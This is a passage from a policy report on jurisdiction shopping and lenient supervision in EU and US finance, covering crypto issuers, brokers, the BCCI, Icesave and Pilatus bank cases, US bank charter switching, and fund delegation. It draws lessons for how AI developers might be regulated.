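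It is also unclear whether the extra offerings came from the United States. The researchers repeated their calculation for each of the other regions, as if that region had benefited. North America's result was small but positive, at about 1.3, whereas a large exodus should have made it fall behind. Some American issuers may still have left while the boom created new ones. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the American report caused the change, and they say other events in crypto markets could explain the timing.

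Companies that moved may have done so only on paper. The researchers assigned each project to the country of its registered company whenever they could, so a team in California with a Swiss foundation would count as European. When they excluded Switzerland, the UK, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from 13.88 to 5.66, so these hubs accounted for much of the increase, though several had offered clearer rules as well as lighter ones. Issuers also did not need a passport, because they could sell tokens online to buyers in many countries from wherever they registered.

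### Clustering and lax approval

Firms may concentrate in one country for reasons other than lenient regulation. Cyprus and Malta have many English speakers, attractive company taxes and lawyers who know the industry. In 2024, Luxembourg had 55 firms serving retail clients across borders and Germany had 47, yet no one regards both countries as lenient regulators. Brexit also pushed firms to find a new home state, which the German authority gave as the reason so many of its applicants planned to sell abroad.

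Some evidence suggests that firms respond to how an authority treats them. Luxembourg's regulator told the 2022 reviewers that applicants had withdrawn because they found its requirements too strict or cumbersome, or the wait too long. It recorded five withdrawals in two years. The reviewers did not report whether these firms then applied elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the withdrawals led to jurisdiction shopping.

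The authorities also differed in how they treated an applicant's choice of country. The Dutch, Czech and German regulators said they checked whether most of the planned business would take place in the home state. Cyprus and Malta asked applicants to explain their choice too, but reported that most of the firms they licensed intended to operate in several countries. A broker with hardly any local customers would find it easier to justify its choice in Cyprus or Malta. This fits the earlier calculation that small states have the most to gain from leniency.

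But supervision can become lax even when the regulator isn't trying to attract business. If firms come to a small country for its taxes and language, the number of licences can grow faster than the authority's staff. CySEC's shortage of supervisors fits this explanation as well as it fits deliberate leniency. Clusters also don't always keep growing. The 2022 reviewers worried about Malta's unusually high number of applications, but by 2026 the expected surge in cross-border business had not happened. Weak supervision has the same effect on a client in Spain whether the broker chose Cyprus for its regulator or its tax rate.

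There is therefore good evidence that Cyprus supervised firms inadequately and that Malta granted one licence too early. Neither case shows how many firms chose the country because they expected this treatment. Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking where applicants discouraged by one authority later obtained a licence, and comparing how their clients fared with how other firms' clients did.

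### From brokers to AI developers

If an AI rule let developers enter many markets with one authority's approval, officials in the home state would have to judge a product's effects in languages and places they do not know well. If many developers chose the same authority, the workload might overwhelm its officials, even if it had never advertised itself as lenient. A rule on the product itself, like the 2018 limits on CFDs, would protect users without regulators first having to determine whether the home authority had done its job.

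Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas ESMA's figures for 2024 cover 370 investment firms and banks, and the authorities in the 2022 review supervised well over a thousand investment firms, most of them small. Other governments would notice if a frontier developer obtained a suspicious approval, and a review of a single file, like the one in Malta, could cover a substantial part of the market. But a small country that had attracted one of these companies would have much more to lose by refusing it.

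Lithuania already has something like this concentration. In 2024, one Lithuanian firm had about 2.6 million clients in other countries and served 24% of all the clients in ESMA's count. A year earlier, all Lithuanian firms together had about 1 million clients in other countries. A developer with a popular AI agent could give one national authority an equally large responsibility, probably faster.

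Regulators could also measure the harm from CFDs in client accounts. Losses were frequent, came in euros and built up over years, so ESMA had strong figures when it intervened. An AI agent that regularly paid the wrong person would leave similar records. But a model might cause little measurable harm before it helped with one serious cyberattack, so host-state authorities would have no earlier loss rate to cite.

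## Bank licences: failures across borders and leniency measured

A bank can look sound for years and then fail within a week, so its supervisors may get less warning than regulators got from the steady losses on CFDs. Bank failures also show who pays when a home authority misjudges a company that does most of its business abroad. The evidence on leniency is better for American banks than for European brokers, because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same banks and researchers can compare their findings.

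### Branches and subsidiaries

A bank can enter another country through a branch or a subsidiary. A *branch* is an office of the same company, so money deposited there is a debt of the whole bank. A *subsidiary* is a separate company that the bank owns.

| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Licence within the EU's single market | Home state's licence is enough | Needs a licence from the host state |
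| Main supervisor of its solvency | Home authority | Host authority |
| Capital | Shared with the whole bank | Its own |
| Deposit insurance under EU rules since the mid-1990s | Home state's fund | Host state's fund |

The home authority supervises branches because a branch can't be solvent if the rest of the bank is insolvent. The host authority has a smaller role, which includes checking that the branch has enough cash to meet withdrawals. Banks often prefer branches because they can move money freely between offices of one company.

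Suppose a bank takes deposits from foreign savers, lends the money at home, and the loans go bad. If it used a branch, its home state's insurance fund owes the savers. If it used a subsidiary, the fund in the savers' country (the host state) owes them, but the host authority could have refused the licence, demanded more capital or stopped the money from leaving. A developer that serves a country over the internet from abroad resembles a bank with a branch, since the host state has the users but may have few of the company's assets within reach.

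### BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. A holding company in Luxembourg owned its two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, according to Hong Kong's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor*. Managers ran the group from London. A British Treasury minister told Parliament that BCCI did little business in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands (Hansard, 1992). The group had spread to more than 60 countries, and the Luxembourg bank alone had 47 branches in 13 of them.

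No authority supervised the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands were each responsible for one bank, and until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Managers could move a bad loan from one bank to the other before anyone compared the books. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, concludes that the group's creators chose this structure to avoid regulation. It quotes William Taylor, a senior Federal Reserve official, who testified that virtually every other major international bank had comprehensive supervision in its home country.

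The Bank of England was in the best position to stop BCCI, because the group's managers and many of its depositors were in Britain. The Bank had serious warnings by 1990. BCCI pleaded guilty that year in a money-laundering case in Tampa, Florida, and its auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank about false transactions. The Independent reported that Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, considered whether the Bank could have revoked BCCI's licence after the Tampa case.

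The Bank of England still treated Luxembourg as BCCI's lead supervisor, although officials there knew they could not properly supervise a bank that did almost all its business elsewhere. Bingham concluded that the Bank had relied on them for too long, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1992). Abu Dhabi, the majority shareholder, was also financing a rescue, and closing BCCI would have turned possible losses into certain ones. The Bank abandoned the rescue only after Price Waterhouse reported widespread fraud in June 1991, and regulators in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July. The Treasury minister later told Parliament that Bingham had not accused the Bank of negligence or found that events would necessarily have gone differently had it acted otherwise.

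BCCI had about $20 billion of assets on paper when it closed, according to MEED's *Big bills still to be paid*, and The Independent put the missing money at $10 billion. In Britain, the closure froze £250 million belonging to 120,000 customers. At the time, British deposit insurance also covered foreign banks' branches, up to £15,000 per customer, according to Macau Daily Times' *International bank closed in fraud scandal*. Britain's fund therefore had to compensate customers of a bank whose supervision the British authority had largely left to Luxembourg.

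The liquidators tried to recover some of the losses from the Bank of England. As i-law reports, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument that the Bank had breached a 1977 European banking directive by not acting sooner. The liquidators dropped their remaining claim in 2005.

BCCI's subsidiary in Hong Kong had its own licence, and the local commissioner supervised it as a separate bank, but provisional liquidators still took over on 17 July, twelve days after the main closure. Even if a host authority keeps a subsidiary's accounts separate from its parent's, it can't stop depositors from losing confidence in the shared name.

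After BCCI collapsed, the EU required a bank to have its head office in the state that licensed it. It also made that state's deposit insurance fund responsible for deposits at the bank's foreign branches, so that the country supervising the bank would bear more of the cost if it failed. Iceland followed the same rules through the European Economic Area, and they were soon tested there.

### Icesave

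In October 2006, Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three large banks, began offering British savers an online account called Icesave. It extended the account to Dutch savers in May 2008. Landsbanki ran Icesave through branches in both countries, so Iceland's supervisor was responsible for the bank's solvency and Iceland's guarantee fund had to cover roughly the first €20,000 of each saver's deposit.

When Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, about 300,000 British savers had £4.5 billion in Icesave and about 125,000 Dutch savers had €1.7 billion. The Icelandic guarantee fund's share of the compensation was about €4 billion, or more than €12,000 for each of Iceland's 320,000 inhabitants. But the fund was designed to hold only about 1% of the deposits it insured.

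Iceland's supervisor could have told Landsbanki to stop collecting foreign deposits through branches. However, the supervisor had only a small staff to oversee a banking system with assets of about ten times the country's annual output. Landsbanki also needed the deposits because investors would no longer lend it enough money, so stopping Icesave, its foreign savings business, might have brought the bank down sooner.

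The British supervisor knew by early 2008 that investors doubted the Icelandic banks. It pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, which would have needed its own assets, but the bank collapsed before the talks finished. A public warning during the talks might have started a run on the bank. The Dutch central bank had even less time and couldn't simply refuse the branch, because Landsbanki had a passport. Dutch savers deposited €1.7 billion in about five months.

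Another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, ran its British savings accounts through a subsidiary. Within days of the crisis, the British authorities transferred about £2.5 billion of these accounts to ING Direct, a Dutch-owned bank. They had to provide money for the transfer, but they had legal control over the failed subsidiary. They had no such control over Landsbanki, so Britain froze its British assets under a law intended mainly for fighting terrorism and arranged to repay Icesave's savers itself.

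Britain and the Netherlands then asked Iceland to reimburse them for the guaranteed amounts, but Icelandic voters rejected two repayment agreements, in 2010 and 2011. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland follows single-market law, took the country to court, and the European Commission intervened in support of the Authority (EFTA Court, *Judgment of the Court*, 2013). The court dismissed the case in January 2013 (EFTA Court, *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed*, 2013).

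*Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme* summarises the reasoning that Iceland had to set up a guarantee scheme but did not have to pay the scheme's debts after almost the entire banking system collapsed. Iceland, which had licensed Landsbanki, could therefore leave other governments with the immediate bill. The ruling does not settle what a home state would owe today, because the EU has since rewritten the directive.

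The dispute over money continued after the ruling. In February 2014 the British and Dutch authorities claimed up to €3.5 billion from Iceland's fund, according to a note attached to the EurActiv (2013) story. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the deposits, but the estate didn't finish repaying them until 2016, by which time Britain and the Netherlands had carried the risk for more than seven years. Bondholders bore much of the loss because an emergency law had put depositors ahead of them.

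### Pilatus Bank

The MFSA licensed Pilatus Bank in January 2014. It was a private bank with only about €300 million in assets, but its licence came with an EU passport. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who was killed by a car bomb in October 2017, had accused the bank of processing corrupt payments for senior figures in Azerbaijan and Malta.

Malta's anti-money-laundering agency inspected Pilatus Bank in 2016 and found serious weaknesses in its checks on customers, but later told the bank that these no longer existed and imposed no penalty. In 2018 the European Banking Authority concluded that the agency had broken EU law by failing to supervise the bank effectively.

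In March 2018, American prosecutors charged the owner of Pilatus Bank, Ali Sadr Hashemi Nejad, in a case about payments linked to Iran. The charges prompted Malta's regulator, the MFSA, to take control of the bank's operations. On 30 June the MFSA (2018) asked the European Central Bank (ECB) to withdraw the bank's licence, partly because it no longer considered the owner suitable. The MFSA's *Public Notice regarding Pilatus Bank* (2018) announced that the ECB had withdrawn the licence on 5 November.

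The ECB had held the power to withdraw euro-area bank licences since late 2014, but it left routine supervision of small banks to national authorities and had no mandate to investigate money laundering. Even after Malta's request, it took four months to withdraw Pilatus Bank's licence. ECB officials blamed the delay on legal hurdles, according to MTV Lebanon's *ECB shuts Malta's Pilatus Bank after money laundering allegations*. On the day of the withdrawal, Reuters' *ECB shuts Malta’s Pilatus Bank after money laundering allegations* reported that the European Commission was stepping up a disciplinary procedure against the Maltese authorities.

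An American jury convicted Sadr in 2020, but prosecutors later dropped the charges after admitting that they had failed to disclose evidence. The EU's General Court still dismissed Pilatus's challenge to the ECB's decision, rejecting all 11 of its arguments, as Investment International's *EU Court turfs out Maltese bank bid to regain licence* reports. Malta was right to doubt the bank's controls regardless of the American case, but its authorities had found problems with them two years earlier and left the licence in place.

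### Choosing a charter in the United States

American banks can change supervisors without leaving the country. A nationally chartered bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The OCC and most state departments charge fees to the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget (Rosen 2001, *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?*).

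A Supreme Court ruling in December 1978 made a bank's choice of home state especially valuable. Minnesota capped credit-card interest at 12%, but First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, charged Minnesota customers up to 18%. A Minnesota competitor, Marquette National Bank, sued. The judges ruled unanimously that federal law allowed a national bank to charge customers anywhere in the country the rates permitted in its home state.

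Citibank used the ruling soon afterwards. It was losing money on credit cards because New York capped the interest it could charge while high inflation pushed up its own borrowing costs. South Dakota abolished its cap in 1980 and invited Citibank to open a bank there. Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls the following year. Like the small licensing state in the earlier calculation, South Dakota gained thousands of jobs while nearly all the cardholders paying the higher rates lived elsewhere, because the state had fewer than 700,000 people. Not every cardholder was worse off, since some could not have got a card at the old rates.

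Congress gave state-chartered banks a similar right in 1980 but let individual states opt out. Bank Director's *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* reports that Colorado passed a law in 2023 to apply its own caps to loans from out-of-state banks with state charters. After an appeals court sided with Colorado, several other states followed. Because these laws do not affect national charters, consumer lenders now have a strong reason to seek one. A host state that closes one route may send firms to another instead of bringing them under its own rules.

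In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank from supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, cited in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), Countrywide switched because the OCC had begun to look more closely at its property valuations and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. Countrywide ran into severe trouble within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS.

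This is unusually good evidence of a firm seeking a more lenient regulator, but the move cannot explain most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had made many of the bad loans before 2007. The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* adds that the British bank Northern Rock failed although it had only one possible supervisor. Its failure shows that a crisis can happen without regulators competing for banks, but not that competition was harmless in the United States.

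Most charter switches are less dramatic. According to press reports quoted by the Cato Institute (2009), many banks switched to save money, although some also sought leniency. The Richmond Fed reports that most banks changing charters after the financial crisis were small ones moving from national to state supervision. A law professor it interviewed said state regulators were more likely to answer a small bank's phone calls.

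### The same bank under two examiners

Banks choose their regulators, which makes leniency hard to measure. If banks with state charters get better grades, the examiners may be softer or the banks may be safer. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a 1994 law that led state and federal examiners to alternate at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the rotation followed a set schedule, they could compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same bank.

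Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the grade affects its insurance costs, how often examiners return and whether they demand changes. A study of about 45,000 grades given to 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010 found that federal examiners graded the same bank an average of 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. If every difference were a single step, about one examination in ten would have ended one step worse because of who conducted it. The gap was widest for the management grade, where examiners have the most discretion.

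| Change of grade | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

According to the study's abstract, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The ratio calculated from the counts is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for the more serious ones.

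Banks also behaved differently under federal supervision. They reported a share of non-performing loans (those at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest) about 3% higher than their average. They earned slightly less and held slightly more capital, but did not reduce their lending growth. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived. These effects were small, perhaps because banks knew that state examiners would soon return.

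Local economic conditions best explained the gap between state and federal examiners, which widened by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials may have been protecting local jobs and credit. The gap was also smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. There was no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks, since more of them moved into finance in the stricter states.

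The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), criticized an early version of the study. It said state and federal examiners coordinate their work and often join the same inspections, so researchers can't treat their grades as independent. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher grade must be correct, because state examiners may know more about local conditions.

Coordination between examiners is a weak objection to the main result, because examiners who consult each other should agree more often, which would make the measured gap too small. A stronger objection is that alternating visits can show that examiners differ under the same rules, but determining which of them was right requires another kind of evidence.

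### What happens after a switch

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that changed between national and state charters. He used examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. In his simplest comparisons, which took account of banks' finances, switching reduced the chance of a supervisory rating of 3 or worse by 4 to 9 percentage points, from about 12% or 13%. Ratings improved after switches in either direction, so neither system was simply the lenient one. A new regulator may rate arrivals generously to attract banks, or it may know less about them.

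Banks that switch might also be better than their accounts suggest. Rezende therefore used differences in supervisory fees, which gave some banks a reason to switch that was unrelated to their health. In New York, for example, the annual fee jumped from about $13,000 to nearly $37,000 once a bank passed $50 million in assets. With this method, the chance of a bad grade fell almost to zero after a switch. But Rezende acknowledges that this larger effect came mostly from the form of the statistical model, so the range of 4 to 9 points is a safer guide.

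His cases show how switching supervisors can unintentionally hide a bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved from state to national supervision in 2007 and kept its grade of 2, although the OCC had found significant weaknesses. The OCC did not fully examine the bank until June 2008, 17 months after its last full examination, and then gave it the worst grade. Silverton failed in 2009. Colonial Bank failed the same year, after leaving the OCC in 2008 while the agency was preparing to downgrade it. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted such moves by troubled banks, as the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains.

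*Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) takes a more favourable view of competition among regulators. An earlier version covered 1,522 changes of federal regulator between 1983 and 1999. Average return on equity rose from 9.98% in the year before a switch to 11.43% in the year after, and the share of non-performing loans fell. If banks had switched to take more risk, their risk should have risen without a matching increase in profit. The improvement remained after Rosen controlled for mergers, bank size and the year, although most of it then appeared at least two years after the switch.

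Banks were also more likely to switch regulators when they were changing their business, whether to increase risk or reduce it. Rosen suggests that some examiners discourage changes that would give them more work. Switching lets a bank with a sensible new plan escape such an examiner. Regulators also seemed to specialise in different kinds of lending, which fits Tiebout's idea of people sorting themselves among towns.

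However, the fall in non-performing loans is ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks report fewer of them under softer examiners, so a switch could improve the figures without improving the loans. Results also depend on the period studied. An earlier study by Rosen found that banks that switched between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks, according to American Banker's *Research Scan*. Rosen (2005) later found higher returns among banks that switched from 1992 onwards, but Rezende notes that these banks were also more likely to fail.

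### Lending across borders

Researchers cannot alternate examiners across countries, so they compare countries' rules with where banks lend. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied lending from 26 countries to about 120 others between 1996 and 2007 and found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter regulation than their home country. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lax rules alone were not enough to attract large sums.

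Strict rules at home can also affect how a bank behaves abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, examined 155 banks' lending to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks from countries with tighter limits on their activities had looser lending standards abroad, as did those facing lower barriers to entry at home. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with looser standards abroad, but more weakly. The pattern was stronger when the home authority supervised less effectively. A state that restricts its banks' risky business may therefore push some of it abroad unless it also supervises what they do there.

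Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, give a more optimistic account. In the 916 cross-border takeovers they studied, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the targets' countries. Share prices rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter. Investors may have expected these buyers to manage the banks better. However, share prices do not measure the risk to depositors or taxpayers.

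None of these studies can fully separate regulation from other reasons banks enter a country. They give good evidence that rules and cross-border business are related, but weaker evidence of how much business would return if the rules were the same everywhere.

### Whether leniency causes failures

Agarwal and colleagues found larger gaps between state and federal grades in states where more banks failed. At individual banks, a gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank", which is one that examiners have graded 4 or 5. The gap therefore predicts a later bad grade, not necessarily insolvency. The researchers say that concluding leniency caused these outcomes would need further assumptions. A recession could both make a state's examiners softer and cause more of its banks to fail.

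Rezende's evidence on failures has a similar limit. Among banks with the same grades, about 0.74% of those that had switched charters in the previous four years failed or needed federal assistance each year, compared with 0.27% of the others. When he ignored the grades, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that recent switchers had better grades than their risk deserved. It does not show that they would have survived under their old regulator.

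Later research comes closer to a causal answer. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when the regional supervisor of savings banks in several southern states moved its office from Arkansas to Texas in the 1980s. Most of its staff did not follow, so examinations fell sharply. The savings banks it supervised then grew faster and made riskier loans than comparable institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed, at greater cost. Supervision therefore seems to prevent some failures. But these savings banks had not chosen a lenient regulator, and losing examiners is a bigger change than getting slightly more lenient ones.

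Granja and Leuz (2024), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that the OTS's former banks faced stricter supervision after the agency closed and they moved to other regulators. These banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%, concentrated among well-capitalised banks. This weakens the argument that banks need a lenient regulator to keep lending, but the study did not measure bank failures.

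The evidence is strongest that examiners apply the same rules differently and that banks respond by changing how they run their business and which supervisor they choose. It is still unclear how many failures result from that choice, since a weak bank may seek a lenient supervisor and then fail because of its existing weaknesses. Authorities for AI would have even fewer failures to study. Two of them could still measure leniency early by assessing the same systems separately and comparing their decisions, much as the alternating visits made it possible to do for banks.

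## Investment funds: domicile in one country, management in another

An investment fund pools savers' money and buys shares, bonds or other assets with it. Its *domicile* is the country under whose law it exists, and the authority there supervises it. A fund can have its domicile in Luxembourg or Ireland, its investment managers in London or New York, and its savers all over Europe. Bank examiners can usually visit the people who decide which loans to make, but a fund supervisor often can't visit the people who choose the investments, because they may work on another continent.

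### Four parties and their supervisors

Suppose a saver in Madrid puts money into a Luxembourg fund that buys American shares.

| Party | What it does | Place in this example | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Owns the investments for the savers | Luxembourg | CSSF, the Luxembourg regulator |
| Management company | Bears legal responsibility for running the fund | Luxembourg | CSSF |
| Delegated manager | Chooses the investments under a contract with the management company | New York | US Securities and Exchange Commission |
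| Depositary | Keeps the fund's assets safe and checks on the management company | Luxembourg | CSSF, with the ECB for large banks |

The management company can hand work to the New York manager, but it stays responsible for the result. Spain's regulator mainly polices local advertising and sales.

Under EU law, a *UCITS* is a fund that meets the EU's rules for sale to the general public. Every other fund, such as a hedge fund or private equity fund, is an *alternative* fund, and its manager falls under a directive called the AIFMD.

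Funds domiciled in Luxembourg held €6.6 trillion at the end of May 2026 and those domiciled in Ireland held €6.2 trillion, according to the *Investment Fund Industry Fact Sheet May 2026 Data* (2026) from EFAMA, the European fund managers' trade association. These were 24% and 23% of all fund assets in 29 European countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Turkey. Together, the two countries had 59% of UCITS assets but only 23% of alternative fund assets, less than Germany alone.

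Ireland and Luxembourg's share of UCITS is probably still rising. *Trends in the European Investment Fund Industry* (Tilley, Yang and Vacic, 2026) reports that Irish and Luxembourg UCITS took in €205 billion of the €251 billion in net new money for all 29 countries in the first quarter of 2026. The two countries are even more dominant in sales abroad. ESMA (2026) found that Luxembourg accounted for 59% and Ireland for 30% of the notices that funds must file before going on sale in another member state.

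Much of the investing happens outside the hubs where the funds are domiciled. *Analysing the manager home bias* (2025), from the German fund association BVI, estimates that companies from outside the EU manage more than half the assets of UCITS whose managers pick investments instead of tracking an index, while companies from the fund hubs manage only 8%. These percentages are approximate because BVI used each company's headquarters to represent where its managers work.

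### Two passports and a gate

The passport for brokers depends on a licence for the firm, while a UCITS needs approval for both the fund and its management company. EU law also limits what the fund may own, for example by making it spread its money over many investments, and requires it to let savers withdraw on request. These rules protect the saver in Madrid even if the Luxembourg authority supervises the management company badly.

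The AIFMD requires the manager to be licensed but leaves the fund much freer. In return, its passport covers sales only to professional investors, such as pension funds and insurers. Each host state decides whether ordinary savers may also buy alternative funds.

A New York manager with a fund in the Cayman Islands gets neither passport. It can still sell to professional investors through *private placement*, under each host state's own rules for funds without a passport. The AIFMD sets minimum conditions, including information for investors and cooperation between supervisors. A host state can add conditions or disallow private placement entirely. Approval by the Cayman authority therefore does not by itself give the fund access to any European market, and a manager that wants to sell in ten states has to meet each state's requirements.

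However, the rules apply only when a manager markets a fund, so an investor who approaches the manager unprompted can usually still buy it.

### LuxAlpha

LuxAlpha was a UCITS in Luxembourg that entrusted its money to Bernard Madoff, a New York broker. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money and made up the profits. LuxAlpha's depositary, a Luxembourg subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS, should have kept the fund's assets safe or supervised whoever did, but it left them with Madoff's own firm. Madoff's firm therefore both claimed to have bought the shares and confirmed that they existed.

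The other parties offered little independent protection, because the depositary and a management company that should have checked on each other both belonged to UBS. A lawsuit by the trustee liquidating Madoff's firm names both among the defendants (Madoff Trustee's *Amended Complaint*).

LuxAlpha reported net assets of $1.4 billion on 17 November 2008, less than a month before Madoff's arrest. By the following April it had about €38.8 million (roughly $50 million) left, according to Business Standard's *UBS must transfer Madoff-linked funds to liquidator*. Part of the $1.4 billion was fictitious profit, so investors had paid in less than they appeared to have lost.

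The CSSF investigated whether UBS had met its duties as depositary, and in February 2009 it sent the bank its findings and asked for a written response (CSSF's *The Madoff case* (2009)). But the regulator could not award compensation, and said that only the ordinary courts could decide who was liable and for how much.

A Luxembourg court ruled in March 2010 that investors could not themselves sue UBS, the depositary, or the fund's auditor, because only LuxAlpha's liquidators could bring those claims. Deminor, a firm advising investors, objected that this deprived them of rights under EU law. An appeal court largely confirmed the ruling in July 2014, in a case brought by a French company that had asked for its money back the day after Madoff's arrest (Arendt & Medernach, *Madoff fraud*, 2014). Swissinfo's headline, *UBS cleared in Madoff case*, overstates the first ruling, which did not decide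 whether the bank had done its job.

Such cases can take many years. A second Luxembourg fund, LIF, had the same liquidators and had also invested through UBS. In June 2025, more than sixteen years after the fraud came to light, the liquidators agreed that Madoff's other victims would get $498.3 million, the total LIF had withdrawn from his firm. LIF expected $45.1 million on its own claim, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It also promised the trustee 15% of anything it won from UBS in a separate Luxembourg lawsuit. People who had invested with Madoff through funds like these could also apply to a US Justice Department compensation fund.

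HSBC's Luxembourg company has faced a similar claim since 2009 from Herald, another fund that invested with Madoff. After Luxembourg's highest court rejected an appeal in October 2025, HSBC set aside $1.1 billion, as The Standard's *HSBC to book US$1.1 billion provision after Luxembourg court ruling* reports.

At the time of the fraud, EU law made a depositary liable for failing in its duties but left the details to national law. Savers in two UCITS with the same passport could therefore have different rights, depending on the funds' home states. The UCITS V directive changed this in 2016. If securities in custody go missing, the depositary must now replace them or pay their value without undue delay, even if it had passed them to another firm. It avoids liability only if it proves that the loss was unavoidable and caused by an external event beyond its reasonable control. The implementing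 rules also count securities as lost if they never existed, which covers a fraud like Madoff's. Investors can claim directly from the depositary, as long as nobody is paid twice or treated unfairly.

UCITS V gives the depositary a strong financial reason to check a firm like Madoff's before relying on it. It also gives savers a defendant inside the EU with money to pay them, though it does not protect them from bad investments.

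### When a management company is only a letterbox

A letterbox entity is a licensed company with few staff and little decision-making in the state that licensed it. Brexit made such companies a pressing concern because British managers were about to lose their EU passporting rights. They could regain access to the EU market by setting up a small company in Luxembourg or Dublin and delegating nearly all the work back to London.

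ESMA responded with two opinions in 2017. The general one, in May, told authorities to reject firms that wanted an EU passport while "essentially performing all substantial activities or functions outside the EU", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *ESMA issues opinion on supervisory convergence* (2017). The second, in July, applied this to fund managers. ESMA's *Opinion to support supervisory convergence in the area of investment management* (2017) contains several tests that an authority can apply to an actual company:

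- Fewer than three full-time local staff, or the equivalent, for managing investments and risks or monitoring delegates should trigger extra scrutiny, even at a small company.
- The company must do some of the investment or risk management for every fund. It can't make up for an empty operation at one fund with a well-staffed one at another.
- If it follows an outside adviser's recommendations without a proper analysis of its own, the authority should treat the adviser as the real manager.
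- Supervisors should be able to visit without notice, meet senior managers within a day, and get access to the delegates' data and premises.

ESMA also said that an authority should refuse a firm that chose its state to avoid stricter standards in another state where it plans to do most of its business. This test depends on the firm's motive, which is hard to prove because a fund manager, like a broker in Cyprus, may have good reasons for its choice.

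The tests allow more delegation than they might seem to. A company may not delegate investment management functions "to an extent that exceeds by a substantial margin" what it does itself, but those functions include both choosing investments and managing risk. A Dublin company can therefore let a manager in New York choose every investment, keep the risk management itself and argue that it has retained enough.

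ESMA later asked for tighter legislation. In a letter quoted in Markets Media's *Global fund delegation may be restricted*, it said that relying on firms outside EU supervision raised concerns about regulatory arbitrage. The revised AIFMD, which member states had to apply from 16 April 2026, largely kept the existing system, but managers must now give authorities more information about their delegates and about their own staff and technology. They also need at least two people who live in the EU and run the business full-time. According to *AIFMD II update 1* (2025), from the Dutch regulator AFM, the staffing rule also covers UCITS managers.

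Two people is a low minimum for a company that may be responsible for more than a hundred funds. They must live in the EU but need not live in the state that issued the licence. *AIFMD 2 changes relating to delegation, authorisation, reporting and conflicts of interest*, from the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, told clients that the new staffing requirements went no further than what Ireland's central bank already expected. The extra reporting may prove more useful, since it will let authorities compare companies. However, Walkers' *AIFMD II 101 Part 3* (2024) notes that the data on delegation can't show on their own whether a company has enough substance.

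### The case for delegation

A saver in Madrid who wants American shares may be better off with a manager in New York who has followed American companies for years. If every fund had to employ its managers in its home country, Luxembourg would need specialists in Brazilian bonds and Japanese property, and small funds could not afford them. Delegating management lets one team serve funds in many countries and spread its costs. Furio Pietribiasi, who runs an Irish fund company, told Funds Europe that regulators should care about the quality of oversight, not the manager's location.

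The best recent evidence on that oversight comes from the Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of delegation in the Irish funds sector* (2026). The bank collected data from all 125 management companies then authorised, reviewed documents from about 40 and visited 21. It concluded that most oversaw their delegates well and that a small number fell materially short of its expectations. It gave those companies deadlines to improve.

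It found the weaknesses one would expect when a parent company makes the decisions. At some companies, local managers sat on group committees but had little influence there. Some relied on delegates' reports because they lacked the up-to-date data to challenge them. Others had given little thought to what would happen if an outside manager could no longer do the job. The 21 companies it visited ran about 3,000 funds, an average of more than 140 each, so a few overstretched people could affect many savers.

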